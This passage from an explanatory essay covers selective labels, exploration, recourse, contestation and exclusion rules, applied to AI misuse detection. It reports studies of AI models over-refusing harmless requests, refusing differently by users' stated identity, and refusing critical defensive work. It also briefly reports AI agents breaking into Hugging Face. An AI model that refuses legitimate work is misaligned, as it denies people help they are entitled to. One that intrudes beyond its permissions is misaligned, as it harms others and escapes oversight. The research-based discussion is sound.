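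Whether the mistake lasts depends on how many majority candidates compete with each minority candidate. With one candidate from each group, the majority candidate is sometimes weak enough for the minority candidate to be hired despite the low estimate, and each such hire improves the data. With many majority candidates, at least one nearly always looks good enough to be hired instead. Komiyama and Noda prove, for a model with one observable characteristic, that permanent underestimation becomes a substantial risk when there are slightly more than log₂ N majority candidates for each minority candidate, where N is the number of hires. For 1,000 hires, the threshold is about ten majority candidates.

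Exploration would fix this, but a firm that explored would bear the cost of its bad hires while all the others shared the information. Komiyama and Noda therefore propose a subsidy equal to the gap between a worker's UCB score and ordinary estimate. The total subsidy grows at roughly √N. In a cheaper version, the government stops subsidizing a group once firms have enough data to keep learning about it on their own, and the total hardly grows with N.

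They also study the Rooney Rule, an American football policy that requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate for senior jobs. An interview lets a firm learn about a candidate before committing to hire them, and it works well if it reveals a lot. But when a firm can interview only two people, the rule can take a place from a majority candidate who is the better prospect, and this can keep happening for as long as the rule is in force. In the simulations, using the rule for the first 100 of 1,000 hires and then dropping it led to less regret and fairer hiring.

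A company that runs one assistant has more reason to explore than these firms, because it makes all the later decisions itself, but it may still prefer to stop exploring. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) works out the best policy for a decision-maker who can't tell applicants apart and doesn't know the share p who will succeed. Accepting someone earns 1 − c if they succeed and loses c if they fail, so accepting people is worthwhile on average if p is above c. Rejecting someone earns nothing.

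Wei finds that the best policy depends on how much the decision-maker values the future. Suppose a reward loses 1% of its value for each decision it is delayed, so a reward 100 decisions away counts for 37% of its full value. The best policy is then to be lenient at first, when information is most useful, and to raise the cutoff towards c as the record grows. If the record falls below the cutoff, the decision-maker stops accepting people and, with no new data, never starts again. This policy maximises expected reward, but it can permanently exclude a good group that had an unlucky start. If the decision-maker instead cares only about the long-run average reward, the best policy always leaves some chance of acceptance, however bad the record.

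This calculation doesn't count a rejected person's own loss, so a policy that is optimal by this standard is optimal for the lender. Wei notes that the cost of a rejection can't be known when it depends on an outcome nobody sees, and sets it to zero.

### Giving everyone some chance

In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulate a new bank that can profit if at least 70% of its borrowers repay. The bank starts with a cautious credit-score cutoff, collects repayment data from its borrowers, then switches to a model trained on that data. On a scale from 300 to 820, starting cutoffs of 650 or more led to practically useless decisions, and more data from the same borrowers did not help. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that a bank that starts too strict will stay too strict if it changes its model only when it sees an error. The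 best policy may be a fixed cutoff, but the bank can't find it by using fixed cutoffs while it learns.

They propose giving every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance, even a small one. The bank can then use the weighting method that failed in the bail example because some defendants had no chance of release. But if the bank accepts only 2% of a certain kind of applicant, each one it accepts counts as 50, so a single unusual borrower can distort the estimate.

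Kilbertus and colleagues reject pure exploration, which would accept or reject everyone at random, because it would mean "releasing defendants by a coin flip". One of their alternatives accepts everyone the model predicts will do well, and accepts others with a probability that falls as their score gets worse. They tested such policies on records of offenders in Broward County, Florida, whom the risk tool COMPAS had scored. A fixed cutoff did slightly better at first, but after 100 of the 200 rounds the exploring policies were ahead, even counting their early mistakes. For the test, the researchers treated the Florida records as complete, although they think these records are probably missing outcomes too.

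Random acceptance means that two people with identical records can get different answers. Chien and colleagues note that this might seem fair in lending but could violate the constitutional right to equal treatment if US courts used it when predicting reoffending. It is also hard to explain to someone who was turned away by chance.

A system can explore without randomness. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest accepting every nth applicant, and *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a learner that sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts can learn, without randomness, anything it could learn in the easiest standard setting, where it sees every outcome. But a system that accepts every tenth applicant may refuse a ninth who is no different, and a dishonest applicant who worked out the pattern could wait for the right moment. A lottery gives identical people the same chance, and without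 it the system would refuse them all. That is a good defence of a lottery for loans or for access to an assistant, but a weaker defence of keeping people in jail because they lost a draw.

### Repairing a censored system

Chien and colleagues compare exploration with recourse. They simulate a lender over 12 periods with 100 new applicants in each. One group makes up 15% of the population, and the lender's first data set leaves out every member of the group who repaid, so the first model predicts that everyone in the group will default. Each period the lender retrains the model, approves everyone the model predicts is more than 50% likely to repay, and adds their outcomes to its data. Rejected applicants can try again.

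Under random approval, the lender accepts 1% of the applicants the model rejects. A variant favours those with the lowest predictions. Under recourse, the lender tells rejected applicants what to change, and the simulation assumes they all do so before reapplying. A variant of recourse guarantees approval to applicants who make the changes, even if the model has changed since. The table shows the main setting, in which all the features affect repayment. The AUC again measures how well the model ranks people.

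| System | Approval rate in the censored group | AUC the lender sees | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.0% | 0.795 | 0.671 |
| Random approval | 14.6% | 0.783 | 0.738 |
| Random approval, favouring low predictions | 21.3% | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| Recourse | 41.6% | 0.767 | 0.727 |
| Recourse with guaranteed approval | 38.2% | 0.766 | 0.733 |
| Guaranteed recourse and random approval, favouring low predictions | 38.0% | 0.767 | 0.736 |
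| Recourse and random approval, favouring low predictions | 48.7% | 0.767 | 0.738 |
| Recourse and random approval | 53.0% | 0.767 | 0.738 |
| No censoring to begin with | 58.6% | 0.779 | 0.777 |

Retraining alone did not help the group, and the lender could not have noticed, because it measured accuracy only on the people it had accepted. On that measure, the censoring system, which rejected the whole group, scored highest of the nine, above even the system with no censoring. A lender choosing by observed accuracy would therefore have picked it, even though its true accuracy was the lowest.

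The approval rates probably make random approval look weaker than it was, because they count applications. Applicants in the random system reapplied about 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.2 times under recourse. The random system's approval rate for all applicants was 18.6%, below the 24.2% of the system with no safeguard, which is hard to explain unless repeat rejections lowered it. The assumption that every rejected applicant makes the recommended changes also favours recourse, because many real applicants couldn't afford them or wouldn't hear about them.

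Chien and colleagues tested seven other settings. In six, the pattern was similar. Random approval let in 12% to 17% of the censored group's applications, recourse let in 19% to 47%, and the two together let in 37% to 54%. The seventh was a more elaborate lending model with seven features, in which the changes recommended through recourse made applicants less likely to repay. There, random approval alone let in 27.1%, recourse alone 8.4%, and the two together 15.7%. The paper recommends combining them when nobody knows which features affect repayment, but in this setting the lender would have done better with random approval alone.

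Recourse can also fail when the necessary change is too large. In a further test, Chien and colleagues lowered the maximum value of one feature from 1.5 to 1. Nobody in the censored group could then change enough to get a loan, so the lender kept rejecting them all. Random approval doesn't depend on what people can change, and it will reach every group eventually.

Random approvals may take too long to help a small group. Chien and colleagues give the example of a censored group that makes up 1% of rejected applicants. If the lender would reject 100 people per period but approves 1% of them at random, it will take 100 periods on average to approve one member of the group, and one outcome is not enough to correct a model. In the earlier example, a group that sent ten requests a month instead of 1,000 would need more than eight years to get its 20 trials.

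Favouring the people with the lowest predictions can speed up learning, but only if the model has badly underestimated the group. In two of the simulated settings, this variant approved 1.2% of the group's applications, compared with about 12% under ordinary random approval. An operator could instead give every group a fixed number of trials, but it would have to know which groups to count. Nobody may have thought to look for a censored group such as people under 35 without a credit card.

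### A trial with real workers

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, explored by hiring real people on oDesk, an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them publicly. She invited data-entry workers to apply for a ten-hour job. Of the 3,767 who applied and asked for $3 an hour or less, she hired 952 at random and rated their work.

The job made a large difference to workers who had never had one on the site. Of those she had not hired, 12% found work in the next two months, and the whole group earned $10 on average. Of those she had hired and given an ordinary short review, 30% found more work, and the whole group earned $27 on average. Experienced workers did not measurably benefit from the same job and review, presumably because employers already knew enough about them.

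Pallais also found evidence that the published rating, not the job itself, helped these workers get later jobs. While employers could see only that they had been hired, they were no more likely than the others to get new jobs. They began to do better in the week after their ratings appeared. This suggests that when an AI system lets someone in, it helps them later only if the result is added to the record used for later decisions.

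Each hire cost Pallais $16.64 on average. The workers' later earnings rose by about $20 in two months and $66 in six, but none of that went to the employer who had taken the risk. Komiyama and Noda describe this problem, which helps explain why employers don't run such trials themselves. Pallais estimates that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the cost.

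Some workers did worse because they were hired. About 18% of those hired did no work and got no rating. Those with ratings of one or two later earned $23 less than the workers Pallais had not hired, though they might have earned less anyway. A fairer comparison is among workers with good ratings, some of whom were chosen at random to get a detailed review. If the review revealed a missed deadline, the worker earned about $35 less over the next two months. The university's ethics committee had foreseen this kind of harm and did not let Pallais write detailed comments about workers with low ratings.

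A loan can do more damage than a bad review. Chien and colleagues point out that people may take a loan offer as a sign that the lender expects them to repay. If they default, they may be unable to borrow again for years. Favouring applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repaying makes this worse, because it places most of the risk on the people most likely to default. A lender could reduce the harm by telling applicants that the loan is a trial, absorbing the loss if they default, and using the default to retrain its own model without reporting it to credit agencies.

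In misuse detection, the person who gets a trial usually benefits, and possible victims bear the risk. Telling users that their access is a trial is not the same as getting consent from those victims.

### Dangers too great to test

A cutoff of 90% implies that one misuse is about as bad as nine wrongful refusals. That may be reasonable for spam. For malware that could shut down a hospital, an operator might tolerate only one misuse in 1,000 requests, and 20 trials would then prove almost nothing. The agent would need about 3,000 trials with no misuse to be 95% confident that the true rate was below that limit. At 20 trials a month, this would take more than 12 years. Exploration therefore needs more trials when the potential harm is more serious, and each trial also puts more at risk.

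Operators can reduce the risk of accepting people the model would turn away by limiting how far below the usual cutoff they go. The algorithm in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) accepts everyone above the cutoff and, as a trial, randomly accepts some people between the cutoff and a lower limit. The limit controls how risky a trial can be, and the probability of acceptance controls how often trials happen. But someone the model has mistakenly placed far below the limit gets no trial, so the worst errors go uncorrected unless the operator later lowers the limit.

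A limited trial gives people part of what they asked for. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) adds an intermediate action that carries less risk than full acceptance but gives only a noisy view of the outcome. A lender might offer $200 before $20,000, and an assistant might help a flagged user repair their own program but not scan someone else's network. The evidence is weaker because someone who repays $200 may still default on $20,000, and a patient attacker can behave well until the limits are lifted.

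With supervised access, a person checks each answer before the user sees it, or the code runs only in a closed test environment. The operator can then learn from an attempted misuse without letting it succeed. A person can easily check twenty requests a month. But users who know that someone is watching may behave better, so their good conduct is weaker evidence of what they would do unsupervised. If the operator doesn't tell users about the supervision, it is secretly watching them because of a score.

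None of these measures is enough when a single success could be catastrophic and a reviewer might not recognise the danger in time. An operator should not give instructions for a biological weapon to a random sample of people to learn who would use them. Reports to the police raise a similar problem, because exploring would mean not reporting some people who seem about to attack someone. In such cases the operator has to learn in other ways, such as from past cases in which some reviewers were more lenient than others.

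Even safe exploration that uses few resources may not help a person whose group really is risky. Suppose a novelist's questions about poisons put them in a group in which half the requests are malicious. More trials would only make the agent's estimate of that figure more precise, and the agent would keep turning the novelist away unless it learned something that distinguished them from the rest of the group.

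## How can a person supply evidence that changes the decision?

To get their access back, the novelist who asks about poisons has to show the operator something that sets them apart from the malicious users in their group. They can change what the detector sees and try again, which is recourse, or show that the decision was wrong, which is contestation. Both require evidence that is hard to fake, and AI tools that write convincing documents are making such evidence scarcer.

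### Finding the cheapest change

Researchers treat recourse as an optimisation problem. For a person with record x, the task is to

minimise cost(a) over all feasible actions a, such that f(x after a) = the desired decision

where f is the rule that turns a record into a decision. Feasible actions exclude anything the person can't do, such as becoming younger. The cost can be money, time or effort. If there is no such action, the prediction is fixed.

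Suppose the assistant's detector adds up points and flags any account with ten or more. One user has 13 points, partly because they run a script that sends the assistant hundreds of harmless requests an hour.

| Action | Points removed | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Send proof of a research post | 3 | 2 hours |
| Switch off the script | 3 | 5 hours of manual work |

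The user has to lose at least four points. The easiest way is to verify their identity and send proof of a research post. Someone without a research post can't send that proof, so the answer for them seems to be to verify their identity and switch off the script.

But actions can have side effects. Switching off the script also cuts the number of requests per hour, which might remove another two points, so the user wouldn't need to verify their identity. Huang and Grote explain that many recourse methods miss such effects because they look for the most similar record that would have passed and treat its features as independent. Karimi and colleagues proposed searching for the action that takes the least effort instead, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change. The effort also varies from person to person, so the easiest change for one user may be impossible for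 another.

### Improving the outcome or only the signal

Some changes a person makes reduce the chance of the predicted outcome, while others only make their record look better. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2026) describes a programme that Apple offers to some people it has refused a credit card. One applicant had to pay off an old debt and cut their card balances from over $4,000 to under $670 in four months. Someone with less debt is more likely to repay, so these steps reduce the applicant's risk of default as well as improving their record. By January 2024, Apple had approved more than 200,000 people who completed the programme.

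The applicant might have improved their score just as much by moving the debt into a relative's name, which is called gaming because it wouldn't have made them any more likely to repay. The optimisation problem above doesn't rule this out, because it only requires the decision to change, and the easiest way to change a decision is often to change a signal of repayment rather than something that affects it. Lenders can avoid this by recommending only actions that affect repayment.

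That solution is not available to most people whom a misuse detector wrongly flags, because they have nothing to improve. They can change only the signal the detector measures, for example by switching off a harmless script, which makes nobody safer. Misusers can often make the same change, in which case it is useful evidence only if innocent users are more likely than misusers to make it.

### When advice expires

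Suppose the user spends three weeks getting a letter from their university, and the operator retrains the detector in the meantime. The new version subtracts one point instead of three for a research post. The user verifies their identity, sends the letter, and ends up with ten points, so the detector still flags them even though they did everything the operator asked.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. If misusers start sending letters too, the letters will be weaker evidence of innocence, and the next version of the detector will give them less weight. Advice to change a cause of the outcome should last longer. For example, paying off a debt leaves a person with more money to repay the next loan, however many others do the same.

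An operator could guarantee its advice by recording the requirement and approving anyone who meets it before a set date, even if a newer model would reject them. The guarantee should cover the original reasons for the flag but not new evidence, such as malware the user writes afterwards. The operator will sometimes accept people whom a better model would reject, though a short deadline would limit this.

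### When a company gains by offering recourse

Olckers and Walsh ask when a lender would choose to offer recourse. In their example, a profitable borrower earns the lender 1 and an unprofitable one costs it 1.5. Without recourse, the lender accepts anyone with at least a 60% chance of being profitable.

The lender can also set a requirement of size r, up to 2.8, and accept only those who complete it. Completing it makes any borrower worth 0.15r more, for example because they have paid off some debt. A loan is worth 5 to the applicant. Completing the requirement costs a profitable applicant r and an unprofitable one 1.2r, plus a random personal cost between 0 and 10. Applicants complete it if the total cost is no more than 5. If p is the chance that an applicant is profitable, and q_H and q_L are the shares of profitable and unprofitable applicants who complete the requirement, the lender's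 expected profit is

p × q_H × (1 + 0.15r) + (1 − p) × q_L × (0.15r − 1.5)

The lender does best by rejecting applicants below 36.2%, accepting those at 66.1% or above, and setting a requirement for everyone in between. The table applies these formulas to two groups of 100 applicants.

| | 50% chance of being profitable | 65% chance of being profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Without recourse | All rejected | All accepted |
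| Requirement the lender sets | 2.80 | 2.27 |
| Profitable applicants who complete it | 11 of 50 | 18 of 65 |
| Unprofitable applicants who complete it | 8 of 50 | 8 of 35 |

Recourse gets 19 people in the first group a loan, but 74 people in the second group lose one they would otherwise have had. The example uses invented numbers and assumes a high personal burden, so real losses could be much smaller. Still, anyone judging a recourse programme should also check whether it has made approval harder for people who used to get it straight away.

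The lender still rejects people with very low scores. Olckers and Walsh prove that a company stops rejecting people outright only if some requirement makes even an unprofitable applicant worth accepting, or is so demanding that no unprofitable applicant completes it. Otherwise, a self-interested company will offer recourse to people near the cutoff but not to a good applicant whose score is far too low.

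The lender also has to commit to its rule in advance. Even without a commitment, it will want to accept applicants who complete the requirement, but it may also be tempted to accept those who don't. In the 65% group, lending to all 74 applicants who don't complete it would earn the lender a further 6.7 in total. If applicants expected this, few would complete the requirement. The model leaves out retraining, which can tempt the lender to reject people who do complete it. If the lender's estimate of an applicant fell after it made the offer, it might gain by breaking its promise, so applicants would need a guarantee in that case.

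For a misuse detector, a requirement usually works only as a test of which flagged users are innocent. Suppose the flagged accounts belong to 1,980 innocent users and 900 misusers, and the operator treats readmitting one misuser as nine times as bad as wrongly restricting one innocent user. The requirement is then worth offering only if innocent users are more than about 4.1 times as likely as misusers to complete it. If 60% of innocent users and 10% of misusers complete it, the operator frees 1,188 innocent users and readmits 90 misusers. Those 90 count as much as 810 wrongful restrictions, so the requirement is worth offering.

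### When AI makes documents cheap

Now suppose AI tools make it easy to forge a letter from a university, and 30% of misusers can get through. The same requirement then readmits 270 misusers. By the operator's standard, that harm outweighs the benefit to the 1,188 innocent users, so the operator does better to stop accepting letters. The innocent users can then no longer use a letter to regain access, even though their letters are as genuine as before.

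Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study a similar problem in hiring. An employer can see applicants' qualifications and work history, but has to judge their other qualities from "reports" such as cover letters and take-home assignments. An applicant with true quality x can submit a report r above x at a cost of

c((r − x) / θ)

where θ is their skill at inflating reports and c is a function that rises ever more steeply. A higher θ makes the same exaggeration cheaper.

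An employer can raise its standards if all applicants get better at exaggerating by about the same amount. But when some improve far more than others, a strong report may show only that its author is good at writing reports. Qian and Yu prove that as these differences grow, the best hiring rule approaches one that ignores reports and uses only qualifications and work history. They call this "strategic feature collapse". Their measure of the best rule counts the effort applicants put into inflating reports, and an employer that ignores this effort may keep demanding reports that no longer help it choose.

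Such a collapse would seriously harm someone the detector has wrongly flagged, because the operator would fall back on the record that got them flagged. Qian and Yu propose accepting people with strong records directly and offering some of the others an optional route based on reports. Fewer people get in through this route as differences in skill grow, but it captures nearly all of the benefit that reports can still provide.

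This result assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to true quality. This assumption may be too optimistic for misuse detection, since professional scammers are probably better than novelists at forging documents. The operator could ask for evidence that the user doesn't write, such as direct confirmation from a publisher or university. Identity checks in current products also rely on evidence that the user doesn't write.

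### Evidence that the decision was wrong

The operator already holds some of the best evidence, so the user can't forge it. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision under the decision-maker's own standards.

| Kind of evidence | Example for the assistant | What the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | 13 of 20 detectors flag the novelist and 7 don't | The results from the other detectors |
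| The record is wrong | Someone else sent the suspicious messages from a stolen account | The record, and a way to test corrections |
| Evidence the model didn't use | The chapter that the questions about poisons were for | A reviewer who can consider it |

Builders make arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training, so the same data can produce many models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If 13 of 20 detectors flag the novelist, at least 7 must be wrong about what the record supports, whichever answer is right, so a detector chosen at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about the novelist. This seems a better reason to review the case than to restore the account automatically, because most of the detectors still flag it. Even if all 20 agreed, the flag could still be wrong, because models trained on the same censored data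 can all make the same mistake.

A user has a stronger case if the record contains errors. If the operator's own detector would clear the corrected record, the operator can uphold the suspension only by doubting its detector. But users can't correct a record they haven't seen. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its figure for her debts relative to her income is wrong. An explanation that she needed more savings could be true and still not reveal the mistake. The bank could more easily show her its data and ask whether they are correct.

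The novelist's chapter is what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. The flag may have been reasonable given the messages alone, but not once a reviewer has read the chapter. They prove that a perfect model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than a perfect model with less. But real detectors aren't perfect. The user also chooses what to send, so a poisoner could send in a chapter too. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their account assumes the two sides want the same thing, and they leave other cases for future work.

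Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. This covers unfair decisions as well as inaccurate ones. They discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Behm had bipolar disorder, and earlier job reports indicated that it hadn't affected his work. If he had been told that a better test score would have got him an interview, he could have used that to contest the rejection, but only together with those reports. A company might instead have told him that a PhD would have got him the job, which could also be true but wouldn't have helped him.

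The two accounts disagree somewhat about how useful such explanations are. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common kinds of explanation can show at most that a model makes a mistake on some similar record, which is not enough to overturn the decision being contested. Huang and Grote think the right explanation can help, but worry that companies will choose which ones to give. Huang and Grote also accept weaker evidence, because it only has to be strong enough to start a review.

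Both remedies would let people test how changing the inputs changes the decision. Huang and Grote would limit the number of tests to protect privacy, and provide a case worker to help people choose which tests to run. In misuse detection, where tests could also help attackers, a case worker could run them for the user and report only whether there are grounds for a review.

### Explaining yourself to a language model

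Most people who get a refusal from an assistant will explain themselves in the chat. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using 398 requests that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as asking how to impersonate a celebrity on social media for a marketing course. The researchers simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. In some, the user explained the innocent purpose, while in others the user only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk. For each request, the researchers listed the information an innocent user would need and measured how much of it the models gave.

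| Model | First answer | After objections or rephrasing | After an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 43% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 31% | 57% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31% | 50% | 75% |

Explanations helped with all 14 models, and much more than objections did. They also made the worst answer in each conversation more harmful. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful, the average score for that answer rose from 1.5 to 2.1 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.5 to 3.9 with Qwen3-Next-80B. All the simulated users were honest, so the experiment didn't measure how many liars would have got the same help by telling the same story.

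Explanations had less effect on cybersecurity requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 tasks, with and without a legitimate context such as a lab assignment or a security test for a client. Three models' responses barely changed. Context made Claude Opus 5.5 less useful to honest users, since it complied with 53% of the safe requests without context but only 37% to 51% with it. Context also made GPT-5.6 Terra more useful to attackers, since it refused 55% of the risky requests without context but only 21% to 51% with it.

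One reason may be that refusals often come from something other than the model. In the main tests of seven closed models, Saebo and colleagues found that the provider's filters, or an automatic switch to another model, accounted for 99.5% of refusals. A user who then reasons with the model is talking to a system that didn't make the decision. Even a very good reason may not help. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, and it switched to open-weight models that it hosted itself.

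Claims of authority can also backfire. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small open-weight models refused harmless prompts more often when the prompts included professional claims the models couldn't check. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, so the same explanation may work better in one language than another.

An earlier refusal may also make a model less likely to grant a user's later request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of nine models were less likely to grant a small request after refusing an unrelated one, while the two largest Claude Opus models were more likely to. But all nine were less likely to grant it after answering a harmless question, so the refusal may not have caused the drop in the seven.

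### Refusals that depend on who is asking

People who explain why they need something often reveal who they are, and this can affect the answer too. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li et al., 2024) was an early study of how refusals vary with what users say about themselves. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities but not for others, including the beginning of a sentence about collectivist anarchism. Across these prompts, refusal rates differed significantly between users who said they were Black and users who said they were White. A model may refuse a prompt once and complete it another time by chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a consistent gap between groups. Because the comparison leaves out prompts that the model treated the same way for everyone, it overstates how often identity matters in ordinary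 use.

Mentioning a group can be enough to make a model refuse a harmless request. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now old model, refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model responded to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" by declining to say anything that might seem discriminatory. A historian of Jewish life who told such a model about their background to explain a question could make a refusal more likely.

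## How long should a bad mark count?

The novelist who asks about poisons may have nothing to show a reviewer, because the chapter isn't written yet. The only option left is to wait, and how well that works depends on the rule the operator follows after a flag.

| Rule | What one flag does | How the user gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent exclusion | Ends access for good | They don't |
| Fixed expiry | Ends access for a set time | By waiting |
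| Gradual decay | Counts heavily at first, then less each month | By waiting; sooner if the rest of the record is good |
| Probation | Limits access for a set time, with a harsher penalty for another flag | By using the service within the limits |
| Reset after good conduct | Stays on the record until the user completes a run of months without a flag | By avoiding new flags |

OpenAI's seven-day block on its cybersecurity models has a fixed expiry. This is easy to explain, but it treats the day before the deadline very differently from the day after. Gradual decay avoids this. Suppose the detector flags any account with ten or more points, a past violation adds 20 points, and that number halves every three months. One violation then keeps an account flagged for three months, two at once for six months, and four at once for nine. But the points never reach zero. After a year, 1.25 points remain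 from a single violation, enough to flag an account that has nine points for other reasons, and its owner would struggle to work out why.

A suspended user can't build a good record, so a reset after good conduct works only if the operator gives the user some access in the meantime.

### How innocent users fare

Suppose the detector has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each innocent user every month. An innocent user's chance of going two years without a flag is 0.98²⁴, or 62%. If a flag means permanent exclusion, 38% of innocent users lose access within two years and 70% within five.

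With three-month exclusions, the same 38% of innocent users get at least one flag in two years, but they regain access after each exclusion. An innocent user has access for 50 months on average before a flag, then loses it for three, so the share of innocent users shut out at any time is 3 / (50 + 3), or about 6%.

Probation and resets add a second risk, because innocent users can be wrongly flagged again. During a six-month probation, 11% of innocent returning users will get another wrongful flag. If the operator also watches them more closely and this doubles the rate of wrongful flags, 22% will. If a reset requires 12 months in a row without a flag, 78% of innocent users will manage it at the first attempt. The average wait is just under 14 months, less than two months over the minimum.

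These figures assume that all innocent users are equally likely to be flagged, which isn't true of the novelist. Suppose instead that a tenth of innocent users each have a 20% chance of being flagged every month, and the rest are never flagged. The average is still 2% a month. But three-month exclusions would now keep each person in that tenth out for 37.5% of the time, and only 7% of them would complete 12 clean months at the first attempt. Even if they kept some access throughout, they would take more than five years on average to complete 12 clean months in a row. Someone whose ordinary work keeps setting off the detector needs the operator to correct the cause, because waiting alone does little to help.

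### Letting real offenders back in

A shorter exclusion also lets misusers return sooner. The assistant has 99,000 innocent users and 1,000 misusers. Suppose the detector catches each misuser in half of the months they have access, and every misuser starts again as soon as their exclusion ends. The table gives long-run averages, except in the last row.

| Length of exclusion | Innocent users shut out | Misusers with access |
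|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,941 | 667 |
| 3 months | 5,604 | 400 |
| 12 months | 19,161 | 143 |
| Permanent, after two years | 38,037 | Almost none |

Each increase in how long a bad mark counts adds less safety than the one before and shuts out more innocent users for each additional misuser it stops. Going from one month to three shuts out 14 innocent users per additional misuser stopped. Going from three months to 12 shuts out 53, and going from 12 months to permanent exclusion shuts out 132. If the operator thinks a misuser with access is nine times as bad as an innocent user without it, one month is the best of the four options. At 30 times as bad, three months is best, and at 100 times, 12 months is best. Permanent exclusion makes sense only for much worse harms, such as helping someone plan a murder.

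The table probably makes long exclusions look better than they are, because it assumes that misusers stay away. Many would open a new account, which an honest user is less likely to do. The table also leaves out misusers who give up after being caught once.

An operator could start with a short exclusion and lengthen it for later flags. In this example, a user flagged in one month has a 20% chance of being a misuser. The chance rises to 86% after flags in two consecutive months of access, and to 99% after three. But this reasoning also depends on the errors being random. If the wrongful flags all fall on the unlucky tenth, only 39% of users with two consecutive flags are misusers. So before lengthening an exclusion, the operator should check whether the same innocent habit could have caused both flags.

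### Forgiveness when people make mistakes

Game theorists have used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to study how long to hold a bad act against someone. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, but players who will meet again can punish a defection later.

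The harshest strategy, called grim, cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. It can sustain cooperation between players who never make mistakes. But if each player's move comes out wrong 1% of the time, about 2% of rounds will contain a mistake, and the first mistake ends cooperation for good. Two grim players who intend to cooperate have a 38% chance of this happening within 24 rounds, almost exactly the same as an innocent user's chance of being permanently excluded within 24 months. From then on, each player gets about 1 point a round instead of 3.

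Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is milder but repeats mistakes. If Ann defects by accident, Bob defects in the next round while Ann cooperates, then Ann defects while Bob cooperates, and so on until another accident interrupts them. As long as mistakes sometimes happen, however rarely, two such players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations of moves in the long run, so they average 2.25 points a round.

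Generous tit-for-tat interrupts the cycle by forgiving a defection with probability g. The most it can forgive without making defection worthwhile is

g = min{1 − (T − R) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P)}

where T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for both cooperating, P for both defecting, and S for cooperating alone. The formula assumes that later rounds matter as much as the present one.

The first limit on g comes from a player who defects once. They gain T − R, but with probability 1 − g the other player punishes them in the next round and they lose R − S. The second limit comes from a player who always defects. They get T when the other player forgives them and P otherwise, and their average payoff must not exceed R. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so g is 1/3. An accidental defection then sets off two retaliations on average before one of the players forgives.

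Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, 2012) tested how people behave when moves can go wrong. They paid 384 volunteers at a Harvard laboratory to play a repeated game in anonymous pairs, with a 7/8 chance of another round after each one. In the main sessions, a computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew this, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session.

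When the benefit was 4 or more, players cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds, compared with 32% when it was 3. They were also slow to punish, cooperating 63% to 77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many told the researchers they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. Once cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18% to 33% of the rounds that followed, compared with 6% to 28% without errors. The strategies that earned the most in these sessions ignored a first defection, and many of them also forgave after punishing. FORRT's database of repeated experiments lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and it succeeded.

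When the benefit was only 3, the players who always defected earned the most, so patience helped players only when cooperation was valuable enough. Most users of an assistant get a lot from keeping their access, which is a reason to expect that warning them at the first flag and setting an end date for any later exclusion would work.

But an AI provider's situation differs from these games in several ways. A forgiving player risks their own points, while a forgiving provider mostly risks harm to other people, such as the victims of a scam. Every round of the game has the same stakes, but one misuse can be worse than thousands of ordinary ones. A punished player can show good faith by cooperating again in the next round, but a suspended user can't. Users also can't do much to punish a provider that wrongs them, except leave. The games support forgiving small and uncertain offences, but a provider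 can't use them to work out how many months to wait before forgiving someone.

### What happens when a criminal record disappears

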